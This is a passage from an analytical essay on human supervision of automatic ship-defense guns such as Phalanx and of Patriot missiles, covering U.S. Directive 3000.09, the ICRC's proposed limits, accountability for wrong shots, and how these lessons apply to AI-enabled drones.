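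The break-even example, with its invented values, illustrates how much this knowledge matters. Automatic mode there kills an average of 0.02 friendly aircrew a day and saves 18.5 lives per attack. Suppose a poorly informed operator vetoes half of the wrong engagements but also one in ten of the engagements against real missiles. The veto then saves 0.01 lives a day and loses 1.85 lives per attack, so it saves lives overall only if attacks average more than about 185 days apart. A well-informed operator might veto 90 percent of the wrong engagements and only 1 percent of the right ones. That veto saves lives overall if attacks average more than about ten days apart.

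Supervision can therefore be real with seconds left, but only if most of the work happens earlier.

### Has automation hollowed out the operator's role?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, examines air defense systems and several of their accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns. Bode and Watts think an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes. They argue that automation has weakened all three, leaving operators to quickly approve or veto decisions they can't properly assess. Armed forces have worked this way for decades with little public debate, so Bode and Watts fear that it has become the accepted standard of human control and that governments will apply it to new weapons.

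The Patriot cases support much of this. But a study of accidents can't show how often operators catch errors, because an engagement that somebody stops in time seldom becomes public. The history of close-in guns also complicates the idea that automation takes away careful human decisions. Against a missile seconds away, there was no such decision to lose, because people acting unaided would mostly have failed to hit it. The argument is much stronger for piloted aircraft, which a gun in automatic treats the same way as missiles, even though an officer could once have taken minutes to find out who was flying.

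Scharre accepts the evidence from Patriot but draws a milder conclusion. By his count, at least 30 countries have weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles in a supervised automatic mode. He treats them as a bounded form of delegation. They defend a particular place against attacks that may be too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and supervisors on the spot can switch them off. He led the working group that drafted the first American policy on the subject, so he has some stake in this view.

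Phalanx's range is short enough for a crew to keep friendly forces out of it, so there is a real limit on where the gun can do harm. The limit on what it fires at is weaker, because it does not identify its targets. Scharre is therefore closer to the truth about a destroyer alone at sea, while Bode and Watts are closer when friendly jets are flying low and fast nearby.

### The American rules

Scharre helped to write Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve every shot, so a well-considered decision to switch on automatic mode could satisfy it.

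The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that an operator supervises and that engage "materiel targets" in local defense against urgent or massed attacks, including the defense of vehicles and ships with people aboard. Phalanx in automatic on a crewed warship closely fits that description, though no public document appears to record a formal decision about it.

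The exemption covers only the special review. The weapon still needs a legal review and realistic testing, and commanders need specific approval to use it outside the exempt purposes. Its controls must also clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A display that met that standard should have made clear to the Patriot crew that moving the launchers to "ready" would let the system fire.

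Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. This suggests that until then the exemptions mattered more in practice than the review. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone evaded the rules, because weapons in service may all have been exempt or older than the policy.

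The exemption has also grown. In the 2012 version, the U.S. Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons for "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms", and ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version allows the weapon to be placed outside the installation it protects. It also covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this addition would make it easier to develop armed robots.

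Removing the crew weakens the original argument for supervised local defense. On *Stark*, automatic mode could have saved sailors' lives. An uncrewed vessel has no one aboard to save, so under the break-even rule, which counts only deaths, any risk to a friendly pilot outweighs the benefit unless the vessel is protecting people elsewhere. A navy might still accept that risk to keep an expensive ship or complete a mission, but the justification would no longer be saving lives.

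"Materiel targets" is no protection against the accident that Brindel feared either. A jet is materiel even with a pilot in it.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in September, and no revised directive appears to be public. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

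### The limits the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons, but its legal adviser Laurent Gisel stressed to reporters that it is not asking states to prohibit all of them, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It would ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people directly. For the rest, it proposes limits on target types, operating time and area, and use where civilians are present. A human supervisor would also have to be able to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

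Close-in guns already meet some of these limits, and the ICRC cites them as an example of how armed forces restrict such weapons in practice, though it adds that current restrictions don't resolve every concern. Existing practice seems to neglect the limit on duration most, because automatic mode has no built-in time limit. A captain could meet the ICRC's limit by ordering automatic for a fixed period, say an hour, after which the TAO would have to renew the order or return the gun to manual. Someone would then have to check again which friendly forces were nearby. A busy watch might let the order lapse during an attack, so the gun should not change modes by itself when the hour ends.

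The limit on targets is harder to apply. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. These are military at all times, whereas a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian use before the weapon strikes. A navy that uses Phalanx against missiles intends to comply, but the restriction doesn't make the gun any better at distinguishing an airliner or a friendly jet from a missile.

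### Who answers for a wrong shot, and for a gun left off

Governments broadly agree that a machine can't be held responsible. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed a statement in the United Nations (UN) draft text that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and argues that accountability means little unless people also have meaningful control. The American directive puts a duty of care on everyone who authorizes or directs the weapon's use, or who operates it. On a ship, that would include the captain, the TAO and the sailor at the panel.

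If a gun in automatic shoots down a friendly jet, how much blame the captain and the operator each deserve depends on what they could have known and done. The main question should be whether the captain's choice of mode was reasonable at the time. A captain who knew that jets were returning and left the gun in automatic anyway deserves a lot of blame. The operator, who had only seconds to stop the gun, deserves much less, unless someone had warned him or her about the jet. Blaming the operator for failing to use the veto would treat a last-ditch safeguard as if it were the decision to fire.

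Responsibility is harder to assign in the F/A-18 case, because the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" seems not to have understood what the order would do. If so, much of the responsibility lies with the people who designed the controls and the training, and they are difficult to hold to account for a single death. There appears to be no public record of a court-martial over either Patriot shootdown. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons will erode accountability, which could happen in this way even if no one hides anything.

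If a captain leaves the gun off, investigators may have no order to examine. Even after the attack on USS *Stark*, the Navy's charges concerned only readiness in general. A navy could create a record of these decisions by requiring captains to log the gun's mode and their reasons at the start of each watch.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using weapons against drones. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum covers the approval of equipment and does not change the rules for using it in operations, but the idea would be easy to apply on a ship. But if only refusals needed a written reason, captains would have an incentive to choose automatic mode whenever they were unsure, so a fair rule would require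 a reason for either choice.

### How far the lesson carries to AI-enabled weapons

American doctrine is moving toward wider use of the kind of delegation that Phalanx represents. In targeting principles approved in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon adds in the principles that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

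Phalanx shows how much that reply depends on the word "critical". In automatic mode, the gun starts each engagement while a person watches, and it did so long before anyone called such systems AI. A human is in the loop only if the critical decision is the choice of mode. The reply could then describe both a captain who switches the gun to automatic for ten minutes under attack and a commander who releases a swarm of drones for a day.

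The table applies the ICRC's proposed limits to Phalanx and to a hypothetical drone that flies at 100 km an hour for one hour, looking for military vehicles. The two cases differ greatly in what the commander has to foresee.

| Limit | Phalanx in automatic | Invented AI-enabled drone |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Anything whose speed and heading pass the tests | Anything its software classifies as a military vehicle |
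| Duration | Until someone changes the mode or ammunition runs out | One hour |
| Area | About 7 square km around the ship | Up to about 31,400 square km |
| Civilians | Few on the open sea, more near airports and shipping lanes | Often present on roads and in towns |
| Supervision | An operator at the panel, with seconds to act | None if the radio link fails |

The drone could strike anywhere in an area more than 4,000 times as large as the one Phalanx covers, and its commander could not keep friends and civilians out of that area. The figure for Phalanx leaves out stray rounds, which travel farther, but even a radius of 5.5 km gives an area of only about 95 square km.

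The other big difference is that Phalanx uses fixed criteria. A captain who knows that it looks for fast objects heading toward the ship can predict most of its mistakes and route friendly aircraft accordingly. Software trained to recognize vehicles from images may make mistakes nobody expects, for example when a tree partly hides a tractor. The ICRC is especially worried about systems that keep learning after activation, because their behavior could change after the commander has approved their use.

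Better recognition software could make some delegation safer than it is now. Phalanx's criteria are predictable but crude, and software that could recognize a friendly jet from its shape would prevent the error that captains fear. But to rely on that software, a navy would need to know how often it fails in haze, at night and against an enemy who tries to deceive it. With Phalanx, the captain can manage the danger without such statistics by keeping friendly forces away.

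The argument from speed also applies poorly to targets such as parked vehicles. An anti-ship missile leaves the crew seconds to respond, and they may die if they wait. A commander looking for parked vehicles usually has longer. Competition with the enemy may create real pressure to act quickly, but it doesn't make human approval physically impossible, as a Mach 2 missile nearly does for a close-in gun.

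Phalanx is thus among the easiest cases for delegation, so the problems that appear with it, such as supervisors who lack information and confusion over modes, will probably be worse with weapons that range more widely. For the same reason, its small number of known accidents is almost no evidence of how safe those weapons would be.

Governments have not yet agreed on rules that would separate the two. According to a United Nations transcript, a UN expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that included elements for a possible agreement. The draft of that report called for human judgment and control, predictable performance and realistic testing, but the ICRC complained that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

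The report went to a conference in Geneva in November, where states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The conference's president said in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* that some states had refused the word "negotiate". He expects the next talks to settle which weapons the law of war allows states to ban and which they can only regulate.

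The Pentagon is planning a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. States would most likely regulate close-in guns rather than ban them, since even the ICRC would permit supervised defenses against missiles. A limit on targets would change little for these guns, but it would rule out many of the uses on land that make AI-enabled weapons much harder to control.
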